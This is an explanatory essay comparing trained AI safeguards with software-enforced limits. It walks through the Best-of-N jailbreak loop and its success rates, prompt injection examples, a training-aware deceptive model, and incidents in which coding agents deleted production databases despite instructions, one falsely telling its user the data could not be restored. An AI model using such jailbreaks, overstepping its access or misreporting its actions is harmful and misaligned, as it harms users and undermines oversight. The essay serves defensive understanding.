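# When trained behaviour is an adequate safeguard for AI systems, and when it is not

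## Average-case and worst-case safety: terms and arithmetic

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, calculating at each step what is likely to come next given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents, which can also run commands, edit files, read web pages or send email on a user's behalf. Developers want these systems to avoid harm, such as explaining how to build a weapon or deleting a customer's data. They can change what the model tends to do, or they can leave the model as it is and use ordinary software to limit what it can reach. These two approaches give different kinds of assurance, and much of the argument about AI safeguards is about when the first is enough by itself.

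Behaviour shaping means anything that changes what a model tends to do without limiting what it is able to do. Developers do this mainly through training. They first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing, then train it further on examples of good and bad replies. The second stage adjusts billions of numerical settings so that, when asked for a bomb recipe, the model is more likely to refuse and less likely to provide one. Training does not produce an explicit rule, such as "never give bomb recipes", that a computer could check a reply against before sending it. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, is more text for the model to process, and it also makes some replies more likely than others.

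Training gives the developer a model that refuses most such requests, and the developer can measure the rate at which it does not. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post of May 2026, says that model-level measures "shape only what the agent tends to do" and do not determine what it could do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about training a model "to never do X". The resulting guarantee is statistical, and it depends on which inputs arrive and in what context.

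### Attacks and safeguards

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Ho, in *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, gives the example of a customer who coaxes a shop's support chatbot into writing something offensive. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone else plants instructions in content that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an assistant that summarises email might open a message with a line telling it to forward confidential files, written in white text on a white background so that the user can't see it.

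Developers often add a classifier, a second model that blocks inputs, outputs or actions it scores as harmful. An email spam filter, for example, scores each message and diverts those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also diverts more real mail. Trained refusals and classifiers are both probabilistic safeguards, which means they fail on some share of inputs.

A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, and it applies in the same way regardless of what the model outputs or was told. Suppose a company wants an agent to write sales reports and gives it a read-only database login. If the agent tries to delete records, the database rejects the command, whether it came from a misunderstanding, a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A sandbox applies the same idea to the agent's whole working environment, with the operating system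 limiting which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. These controls can fail through bugs or through rules that permit more than their writers realised, but persuading the model does not change the rule.

### Why randomness is not the core of the matter

The word "probabilistic" can mislead readers into blaming the failures on the randomness in how chatbots write. Chatbots normally choose each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. Microsoft (2025), explaining its defences against prompt injection, defines a probabilistic defence as one that may miss some attacks "due to randomness in the system".

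Developers can, however, switch off the random draw and have the model always take the most probable continuation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available, safety-trained models this way on 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak wording. The models still gave harmful answers to between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests. With the draw switched on and 10,000 replies sampled per request, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose to between 17.9% and 99.5%. Randomness therefore increases the risk considerably, because someone who repeats a request may eventually get a harmful answer. Without randomness, the model still fails on certain inputs, and does so every time it receives them.

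Even if a model gives the same safe answer to one wording of a request every time, that also tells us little about how it will answer another wording. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft lists its classifier, Prompt Shields, as a probabilistic defence. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score on every run, so the uncertainty is about which texts it gets wrong.

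A system can also behave randomly and still have outputs it never produces. A program that simulates a six-sided die is random, but it never prints a seven. An agent with a read-only login may issue very different commands on each run, but none of them deletes a record through that login.

An average-case measure is a failure rate over inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, such as last month's customer questions or a published test set. A worst-case guarantee is a claim that a property holds for every input in a stated class, including inputs that an attacker chooses. Passing tests can prove such a guarantee only if the tests cover every input in the class.

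### The arithmetic of rare failures

For harms that simply add up, the useful quantity is expected harm:

expected harm = exposures × failure rate × harm per failure

If a support chatbot handles a million conversations a month and misquotes a refund in one of every 10,000, it makes 100 mistakes a month. At €20 each, these cost its owner €2,000 a month. The owner can budget for this, and better training that halves the failure rate halves the cost.

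A failure rate of one in a billion, at €2 million per failure, gives the same €2,000. If €2 million would bankrupt the firm, or if the harm is a death, the monthly average is a poor guide. The owner then needs to know how likely the event is to happen at all. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, it goes safely with probability 1 − *p*. For *k* independent attempts, all go safely with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

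chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a failure rate of 1%, the results are as follows.

| Attempts (*k*) | Expected number of failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 5 | 99.3% |

At 100 attempts the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of seeing any is only 63%, because some runs contain more than one failure and others contain none. Angell and colleagues consider a service with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million failure rate, and in a footnote they treat the chance of at least one harmful output as roughly equal to the expected count of one. That approximation works only when the expected count is well below one. In their example, the chance is about 63% over a day and 99.9% over a week.

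The formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same failure rate, which is seldom true in practice. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own rate *p*ᵢ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ). A few risky queries can then account for most of that chance.

By the simple formula, keeping the chance of any failure below 1% across a million attempts requires a failure rate below about one in 100 million per attempt. Testing can hardly establish a rate that low. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate *p* is the value at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures: (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p* this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events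 that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

A thousand tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3%. A rate just under that would still produce about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million such tests. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

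The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test, and this condition matters more than the sample size. If a system answers a thousand ordinary customers' questions without failing, that puts no bound on how often it will fail when someone is looking for a question that makes it fail.

### What an attacker changes

Ross Anderson and Roger Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks that illustrates the mechanism. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the central computers were busy overnight, but the encrypted PIN was not linked to the account number. A criminal used a card-encoding machine to replace the account number on his own card with a stranger's, withdrew the stranger's money using his own PIN, and then taught others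 to do the same.

Wear and tear would almost never turn one valid account number into another while leaving the rest of the strip intact, so a test with a million randomly damaged cards could easily have missed the flaw. The measured failure rate would have fairly described the risk to honest customers, but not the risk from a criminal, who could produce the failing input whenever he liked. More generally, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, an attacker who controls a failure route that accidents trigger once in a million times might exploit it 100% of the time.

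Attackers can retry as well as choose their inputs. If a model has a 1% failure rate, 500 independent attempts make at least one success nearly certain, as the table above shows, and a failed jailbreak attempt often takes only the time needed to send a message. Attackers also vary the wording that came closest to working, so their later attempts have better odds than the first. Once they find a reliable input, they can reuse or publish it. An attacker who studies the defence and changes the attack in response is called an adaptive attacker.

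Researchers report the results of attacks as an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacks that succeed or the share of goals that attackers achieve. ASR@N is the share of goals that attackers achieve in at least one of N attempts. An ASR reported without the number of attempts or how hard the attackers tried leaves out most of what a defender needs to know.

Whether engineers can live with such rates by building in redundancy is disputed. *The Economist* suggested in September 2025 that AI developers should imitate Victorian engineers, who overbuilt their bridges because they could not trust their iron. The software developer Willison, in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, objected that this reasoning does not carry over to security, where 99% is "a failing grade" because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. His objection partly holds for layered filters. Two filters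 that each miss 1% of harmful inputs, independently, together miss one in 10,000. But an attacker searches for inputs that both miss, and filters trained on similar examples may well share blind spots. A second filter makes that search harder, but it does not add the safety margin that a second girder does, because nobody is directing the load on a bridge at its weak points.

Engineers have long treated average-case and worst-case safety as separate disciplines. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls a machine subject to random faults "Murphy's computer" and borrows Anderson and Needham's phrase "Satan's computer" for one that faces an intelligent adversary who keeps trying. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob, which noise on the channel may corrupt by accident or an eavesdropper, Eve, may alter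 on purpose. A simple checksum, a number computed from the message and sent with it, catches most accidental errors, but it doesn't catch Eve's changes if she recomputes it after altering the message.

Qi and colleagues express the contrast as two optimisation problems. Write *L*(θ, *x*) for the harm that a model with settings θ causes on input *x*. Safety training usually minimises an average over a fixed collection of inputs *D*, whereas security asks for the lowest possible maximum over every input *x* in the class *X* that an adversary might send:

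average case: minimise over θ the mean of *L*(θ, *x*), with *x* drawn from *D*

worst case: minimise over θ the maximum of *L*(θ, *x*), with *x* anywhere in *X*

Trained refusals and filters demonstrably reduce accidental harm, even when determined attackers can defeat them. Someone who cares only about those attackers may neglect easy measures that protect everyone else. The average-case and worst-case settings also overlap in practice, because ordinary users sometimes provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun.

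### The distinction in alignment theory

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, adopted the same distinction without assuming a human attacker. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) considers events so bad that they must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. Ordinary machine learning scores a system by its average reward, so enough good journeys can outweigh the pedestrian's death. Christiano instead scores a learning method separately on the probability of a catastrophe and on the total reward if none occurs.

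Christiano assumes that during training a judge can look at any record of the system's observations and actions, real or invented, and say whether it is catastrophic. In principle, developers could then run the system in every possible environment before each real use, and if a catastrophic record turned up, train the system against it and start over. He argues that this process converges for a competent learner. But the search grows exponentially, so as a practical substitute he proposes a second system that learns to find situations in which the first one fails, a method called adversarial training.

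In 2018 Christiano explained why that substitute may fall short. If finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds, doubling the testing time uncovers only one more failure, and use in the world, which is far larger in scale than any test, will expose others. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, later described a case in which testing misleads more directly. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a model that behaves well when it detects that it is in training and causes harm afterwards. Clean tests of such a model would not support even the modest claim of the rule of three, because the test inputs would differ from the real ones in the respect that determines how the model behaves.

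Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system meets something unfamiliar and performs badly, from malign ones, in which it continues to act competently but towards a goal nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures in the worst case, but he hoped to rule out malign ones. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* likewise reserves the strictest standard for situations in which something is optimising against the designer. If half of the models that training might produce were safe, and nothing favoured the unsafe ones, the chance of getting a safe model would be a half. If an opponent chose the model instead, they could always pick an unsafe one.

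Some researchers doubt that machine learning can meet a worst-case standard. One reply to that essay argued that the solution with the best worst case will usually still be unacceptably bad. A reader of Christiano's 2016 post pointed out a problem with its assumption that some course of action avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. If the judge looks only at outcomes, an unrestricted environment can cause a catastrophe regardless of what the system does. A guarantee therefore has to concern the system's own decisions or cover a limited class of circumstances.

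Mathematical verification, which would prove that no input leads to bad behaviour, is also difficult, because modern models are very large and nobody has written a definition of "harmful" that a proof could use. For the agent that writes sales reports, by contrast, the requirement that it change nothing in the database can be stated in one line, and the database can enforce it without anyone analysing the model.

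## Two cases without an attacker: sensitive conversations and deleted databases

A chatbot talking to someone who is thinking about suicide and a coding agent with access to a company's database can both do serious harm without anyone attacking them. People in distress rarely look for the reply that will hurt them most, and developers don't want their coding agents to wipe a database. Without an adversary searching for weak points, an average failure rate is a fair description of the risk. Lowering that rate is also the main protection available for the conversations, but databases can be protected much better by other measures that take little effort.

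### How common the conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally raised mood and energy), and that 0.15% seem unusually attached to the chatbot. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

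For a service with a billion weekly users, 0.15% is 1.5 million people a week and 0.07% is 700,000. Suppose each of the 1.5 million receives one reply a week that matters to their safety, and 1% of those replies are bad. That makes 15,000 bad replies a week. If retraining cuts the rate by 65%, 5,250 remain. The 1% is invented for the example, since nobody outside the company knows the true figure, but a 65% cut leaves 35% of the bad replies at any starting rate.

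The retraining spares 9,750 people a bad reply, which is a real gain because most of them will not keep rephrasing the question until they get one. With the number of conversations unchanged, the expected harm also falls by about 65%. It would fall by less if the retraining fixed mainly the mild failures, and we can't tell whether it did from a single compliance rate.

### How OpenAI measured the improvement

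OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desirable and undesirable replies, consulted more than 170 clinicians, and retrained GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. It assessed the retrained model by estimating how often its replies to real users followed the guides, running automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category, and asking psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 replies. Other language models graded the automated tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

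| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies, real traffic | Automated test score, before and after | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The columns use different baselines. The traffic estimates and automated tests compare the new model with the previous version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI chose the conversations in the automated tests because they were likely to go wrong, so a score of 91% is more useful for tracking progress than for estimating risk, and it doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad reply.

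Clinicians judging the same reply agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a failure is partly a matter of professional opinion. Better training cannot raise a model's score much above that level with every clinician at once. An automated grader can give very consistent scores, but they reflect one reading of the guidelines.

The traffic estimates are also weak because OpenAI has to find suicidal users before it can count bad replies to them, and a detector that catches most of these users will also flag many people who are not at risk. If the detector catches 90% of the 1.5 million and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998.5 million, it flags 1.35 million people correctly and almost 10 million incorrectly. Only about one in eight of the people flagged would be showing signs of suicidal intent.

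### Why a fixed rule would do badly

The same arithmetic rules out a hard limit that has software end any conversation a detector flags. Seven of every eight people it cut off would not be suicidal, and the eighth would lose a conversation that might have led to a crisis line. Blocking keywords would be even less accurate. A rule triggered by the word "suicide" would stop a bereaved parent, a nursing student and someone worried about a friend, but miss a user whose only warning signs are mentions of giving the dog to a sister and paying the rent up to March.

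The underlying reason, according to Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*, is that users' intentions are often ambiguous and the right response is not always clear. A request for a farewell letter to one's children may be a warning sign, or it may come from someone dying of cancer who wants help finding the words. The two requests could be identical, distinguishable only by the rest of the conversation and perhaps by things the user never typed.

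Developers do use some fixed measures, such as a banner with a helpline number. A banner is easy to show and does little harm when the user doesn't need it, so developers can use one even with a poor detector. But a model or classifier still determines when the banner appears. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that some content that should have been blocked was not, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was. The safeguard as a whole is therefore probabilistic, even though the software that acts on the classifier's output is deterministic.

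Reducing the failure rate through caution alone leads to over-refusal, which means declining requests that the model should have answered. A model that refused every message about self-harm would score perfectly on a test of dangerous requests, but it would also turn away people who had just decided to tell someone. Developers therefore report the two rates together. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

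### A regression, and a repair in the system prompt

A model's measured safety rate can depend heavily on the form of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one underlying model, reported that Fable 5 gave a harmless reply to 99.34% of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which another model played a user, following a written persona and set of tactics. A conversation counted as a pass only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Fable 5 passed 58% of these conversations, compared with 70% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

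The margins of error were 14 and 13 percentage points, so the drop could be partly due to chance, but Anthropic's reviewers also judged the new model slightly weaker after reading the transcripts. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker. Clinicians dispute these substitutes, and research has not shown that they reduce the urge. The model was also more likely to label users with a diagnosis, such as depression, that they had not mentioned.

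All of these scores came from the model without a system prompt, which is how outside developers receive it through Anthropic's programming interface (API). For its own chatbot at claude.ai, Anthropic rewrote the system prompt to address the faults its reviewers had found, and the pass rate rose to 96%. Later models show a similar gap between scores with and without a system prompt.

| Model (date of system card) | Without system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt |
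|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

With the prompt, Fable 5 refused 0.45% of the harmless questions about suicide and self-harm in the test set, up from none without it. Across ten million such questions, that would mean turning away 45,000 people, most of whom could presumably rephrase and ask again. The 38-point rise in the long conversations seems to justify those refusals.

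The prompt also did not fix everything, and some tendencies from training are harder to change by instruction than others. Fable 5 sometimes agreed with users that self-harm was an effective way of coping, and the new instructions reduced this less than they reduced the other faults. Anthropic reported the same weakness in Fable 5.1 three months later, and again had only partly fixed it.

These tests are also small. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, a margin of 14 points on a score of 58% corresponds to about 50 independent conversations. The September card gives Fable 5's score on claude.ai as 100% instead of 96%, a difference of about two conversations in 50. By the rule of three, 50 conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 6%.

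In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an independent evaluation of more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide.

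The remaining failures tended to occur when a user presented the situation as a practical task, such as writing a short story or a farewell note. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026) that models are not good at spotting distress behind such requests "and they'll still help with the task". Some of these failures are probably unavoidable, given the cancer patient's letter.

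Transluce also found that, apart from resource banners, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the API. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's system prompt raising a score from 58% to 96%. The results may differ because Transluce examined 14 behaviours across several companies, whereas Anthropic tested for faults that it had just written its prompt to correct. If so, the gain on claude.ai is real for those faults but is weaker evidence about others.

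A system with a low average failure rate can still fail much more often for some users. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, and people in a crisis may talk for hours. It later reported more than 95% reliability on a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty. If bad replies cluster in the longest conversations, the few people who have them face a much higher risk than average, and developers need to measure their failure rate separately.

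### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Running each query in a small test once and counting the failures discards information. A query that produces a bad reply once in a million tries will almost certainly pass, as will one that never does, but only the first will cause trouble once millions of people send something like it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each query's failure rate, which they call its *elicitation probability*. If the unwanted behaviour is a specific passage of text, they can calculate this directly by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of the passage. For broader behaviours, they sample many replies to each query and count how many show the behaviour.

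Next they concentrate on the worst queries. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises but spreads out values that would otherwise all sit close to zero. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative

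The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* queries in real use, they set the share to 1/*n*, read off the score and convert it back to a probability. The formula implies that each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *p* for the worst query by 10^(1/*a*).

For example, suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of one in a billion, so −log *p* is about 20.7, and the fitted line has *a* = −8, which makes the factor 0.75. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about one in 5.6 million, and the worst of a million about one in 6,300. Running each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have shown no failures.

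Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on query sets up to a thousand times larger than the ones they had fitted. In their tests on dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a daily failure from a yearly one, but too rough to certify that a system meets a precise target.

Like the rule of three, the method covers only queries that resemble those in the test. It also needs a reliable way to recognise the behaviour. Jones and colleagues studied behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and trying to gain power, which a grader can usually recognise. Clinicians judging replies to distressed users disagree roughly a quarter of the time, so grading errors could easily outnumber real failures if the failure rate is one in 100,000.

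### Replit: an instruction that the database never saw

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs software from requests in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry, spent several days building an application with it and described the experience in posts on X. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes without his explicit permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the application's live production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

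When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked on seeing empty query results and that it could not restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway and recovered the database, so the claim about restoring the data was false. The claim about panic also deserves little weight, since a model generates an explanation of its own conduct in the same way as any other text. The agent certainly had a working login to the production database that allowed deletion.

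Lemkin's freeze was a written instruction in the agent's context, along with the code, the error messages and everything else he had written. It made a destructive command less likely, but the database had no record of it. The database received a valid command from an account authorised to issue it, and carried it out. Writing the instruction in capitals or repeating it might have lowered the probability further, but would not have changed what the account could do.

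Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the deletion was unacceptable and should never be possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production databases, so that the agent would work on a copy while customers' data stayed elsewhere. Masad also announced work on a planning and discussion mode in which the agent could not change the code. Both changes use software to enforce part of Lemkin's instruction.

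A read-only login would be enough for an agent that only writes reports, but a coding agent has to create tables, change them and sometimes delete them. A separate environment lets it do this on data nobody needs. A person, or a deployment program with its own narrow permissions, can then apply the tested change to the live system.

### PocketOS: a login left within reach

An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, shows how such a separation can fail. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, described on X how a coding agent had deleted the company's production database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it had a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted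 PocketOS's data.

To do this, the agent needed credentials, and it found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave authority over everything in the account, including deletion. One request to Railway's API deleted the production volume in about nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the most recent copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. Crane said the agent's instructions included rules against guessing and against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

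Car-rental firms spent the weekend without records of recent bookings, and Crane helped them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later restored the data from separate disaster backups. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the agent had called an old part of the API that lacked the delay Railway applied to deletions made elsewhere. He said the company had since added one.

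Any of several ordinary precautions would have prevented or limited the damage. If the token could manage only domains, the deletion request would have failed. If PocketOS had kept the token out of the agent's reach, the agent could not have sent the request. A delay before permanent deletion, or a recent backup in an account the agent had no credentials for, would have reduced the loss to an interruption. None of these precautions depends on what the agent was trying to do. System administrators adopted them all long before AI agents existed, because people also delete databases by mistake.

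Crane's critics could fairly point out that he or someone at his company had left a powerful token in a readable file. That strengthens the case for hard limits. Software enforced the token's permissions exactly as configured, but they allowed far more than PocketOS had intended. An agent that looks for a way round each obstacle will find such gaps faster than a tired employee would. Anthropic's June 2026 system card says that its model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These attempts were also aimed at finishing the user's task. A rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 incidents per million completions.

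### What makes a low rate enough

Suppose a coding agent deletes live data in one of every 100,000 sessions, and a platform runs a million sessions a month. Ten customers a month lose their databases. Better training might reduce that to one, a large improvement for the platform, but that customer may still lose their business. Separate environments remove most opportunities for the failure, and a good backup limits the damage. With hourly backups, the customer loses at most an hour of data, plus the time it takes to restore the rest.

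Whether an action can be reversed therefore depends partly on how people build the system around the model. The same command was a nuisance for Lemkin, who could roll back, but for two days looked like a catastrophe to Crane, who thought he could not. When the data was deleted, neither of them knew how serious the deletion would turn out to be. A backup that nobody has tried to restore is a weak reason to let an agent run unattended. Backups also help only with lost data. If an agent sends customer records to a stranger, restoring the database does not undo the disclosure.

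Hard limits do make an agent less useful. Some developers want an agent to repair a live system overnight, which it can't do from a test copy. Asking a person to approve every command is slow, and people who see hundreds of requests soon stop reading them. Some products instead have a second model review risky commands, which adds another probabilistic safeguard. But only a small, recognisable set of operations can permanently delete production data, and an agent rarely needs to run them without someone's consent. If those operations are blocked or delayed, the agent can still do nearly all of its useful work.

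Chatbots have to rely on trained behaviour in sensitive conversations mainly because there is no better alternative. A strict rule would shut out many people who need help and still miss some of those in danger, so developers have to keep lowering the failure rate and measuring it among the people most at risk. A database owner can write a strict rule in one line, and has little excuse for relying on an instruction to the model instead. Chatbot failures are not milder, since a suicide is irreversible, but there is more chance to intervene. One bad reply does not by itself cause a death, and later replies, friends or a doctor may still help, whereas a delete command does its damage as soon as it runs.

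## Best-of-N jailbreaking: the experiment and its results

Unlike most users in distress, someone who wants instructions for making a poison may have a program reword a refused request thousands of times. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how far this gets an attacker who knows nothing about the model's workings and puts no thought into the wording. The attack is a short loop:

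1. Take a request that the model refuses and change its surface at random, so that a person could still understand it. For text this means changing letters and capitalisation. For a picture of the written request it means changing fonts, colours and layout, and for speech it means changing speed, pitch and background noise.
2. Send the altered request and collect one reply.
3. Have a second model, called the judge, decide whether the reply is harmful.
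4. Stop if it is. Otherwise go back to the original request and make fresh random changes, until N attempts have failed.

The attacker learns nothing from one attempt that helps with the next, and needs only the access that any paying customer has.

### How the researchers tested it

Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. One is for instructions on making and storing chlorine gas at home. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request in text and 7,200 in images or speech. They counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded, so the results are ASR@N figures. To estimate the success rate at smaller values of N, they repeatedly drew random samples from the recorded attempts instead of rerunning the attack.

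GPT-4o judged the replies using grading instructions from HarmBench. It made recognisable mistakes, such as marking a reply harmful when it only restated the request, so the researchers automatically discarded replies that were very short or nearly identical to the question. They then read every remaining reply that the judge had marked harmful. They counted a reply as harmful if it gave the user relevant information, even if incomplete.

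This manual check may have made some measured success rates too low. When the judge wrongly counted a reply as a successful jailbreak, the loop stopped, and the researchers later marked the request as unbroken even though more attempts might have broken it. They think this explains why success on some models seemed to level off at high N.

### Results on the models of 2024

| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Speech, 7,200 attempts |
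|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when asked once in plain wording, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. A single-attempt test would have rated both as very safe. Most of the attack's successes took far fewer than 10,000 attempts. With 100 attempts per request, it got answers to 41% of the requests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and half from GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. The success rate kept rising with N, roughly following a power law.

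The attack also worked on a model trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. It succeeded on 52% of the requests, compared with 94% on an ordinary Llama model of the same size. Circuit breakers therefore gave real protection, but an attacker willing to try each request 10,000 times would still have got answers to about half of them. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) reported that the attack also defeats reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the smaller o1-mini, it succeeded on about 69% of the requests in 3,000 attempts.

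All of these models have since been superseded, so their percentages don't describe the same companies' current products. Some were also tested with less protection than an ordinary user would have encountered. For example, the researchers switched off the optional safety filter in Google's programming interface because an attacker would do the same.

### Varying the prompt and resampling the reply

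Each attempt changes the wording of the request and randomly samples a new reply from the model. Hughes and colleagues tested what each of these contributes to the attack's success.

First they kept the wording fixed and made each request 500 times with the random draw switched on. This produced some harmful answers, but varying the wording of the text produced them for 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model. With the draw switched off, repeating a request in the same words produced almost no further harmful answers.

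Best-of-N Jailbreaking then tested varied wordings with random sampling of the model's output turned off. The attack still worked. Its success rate on text fell by only 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from the changes in wording.

The researchers found no pattern distinguishing the changes that worked from those that did not. Models given lists of the successful and unsuccessful versions could not find one either. But requests that took many attempts on one model usually took many on others too, with rank correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 between most pairs of models.

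When the researchers sent each successful prompt another 100 times with the random draw on, it produced a harmful reply only about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. With the draw off, a prompt tended to work either nearly every time or almost never. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the attack exploits randomness rather than discovering reliable harmful patterns.

That may understate what the search finds. If a request takes about 100 attempts to break, each attempt succeeds about 1% of the time on average, so a version that then works 30% of the time is much better than a typical one, though still far from dependable. For many purposes the attacker doesn't need a dependable version, because they only need to get the instructions once.

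### Combining it with other attacks

Random variation also makes other jailbreaks more effective. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker precedes the request with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful demands. This alone worked on 6.3% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Best-of-N alone took about 6,000 attempts per request to succeed on 74% of them, and adding the invented exchanges reduced that to 274.

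For images, adding an opening passage written to weaken the model's refusals raised the final success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32% to 70%. A defender who tests against each attack separately would miss these gains. Hughes and colleagues did little to optimise their random changes, so the published rates are not an upper limit for the method.

### What the judge counts as a success

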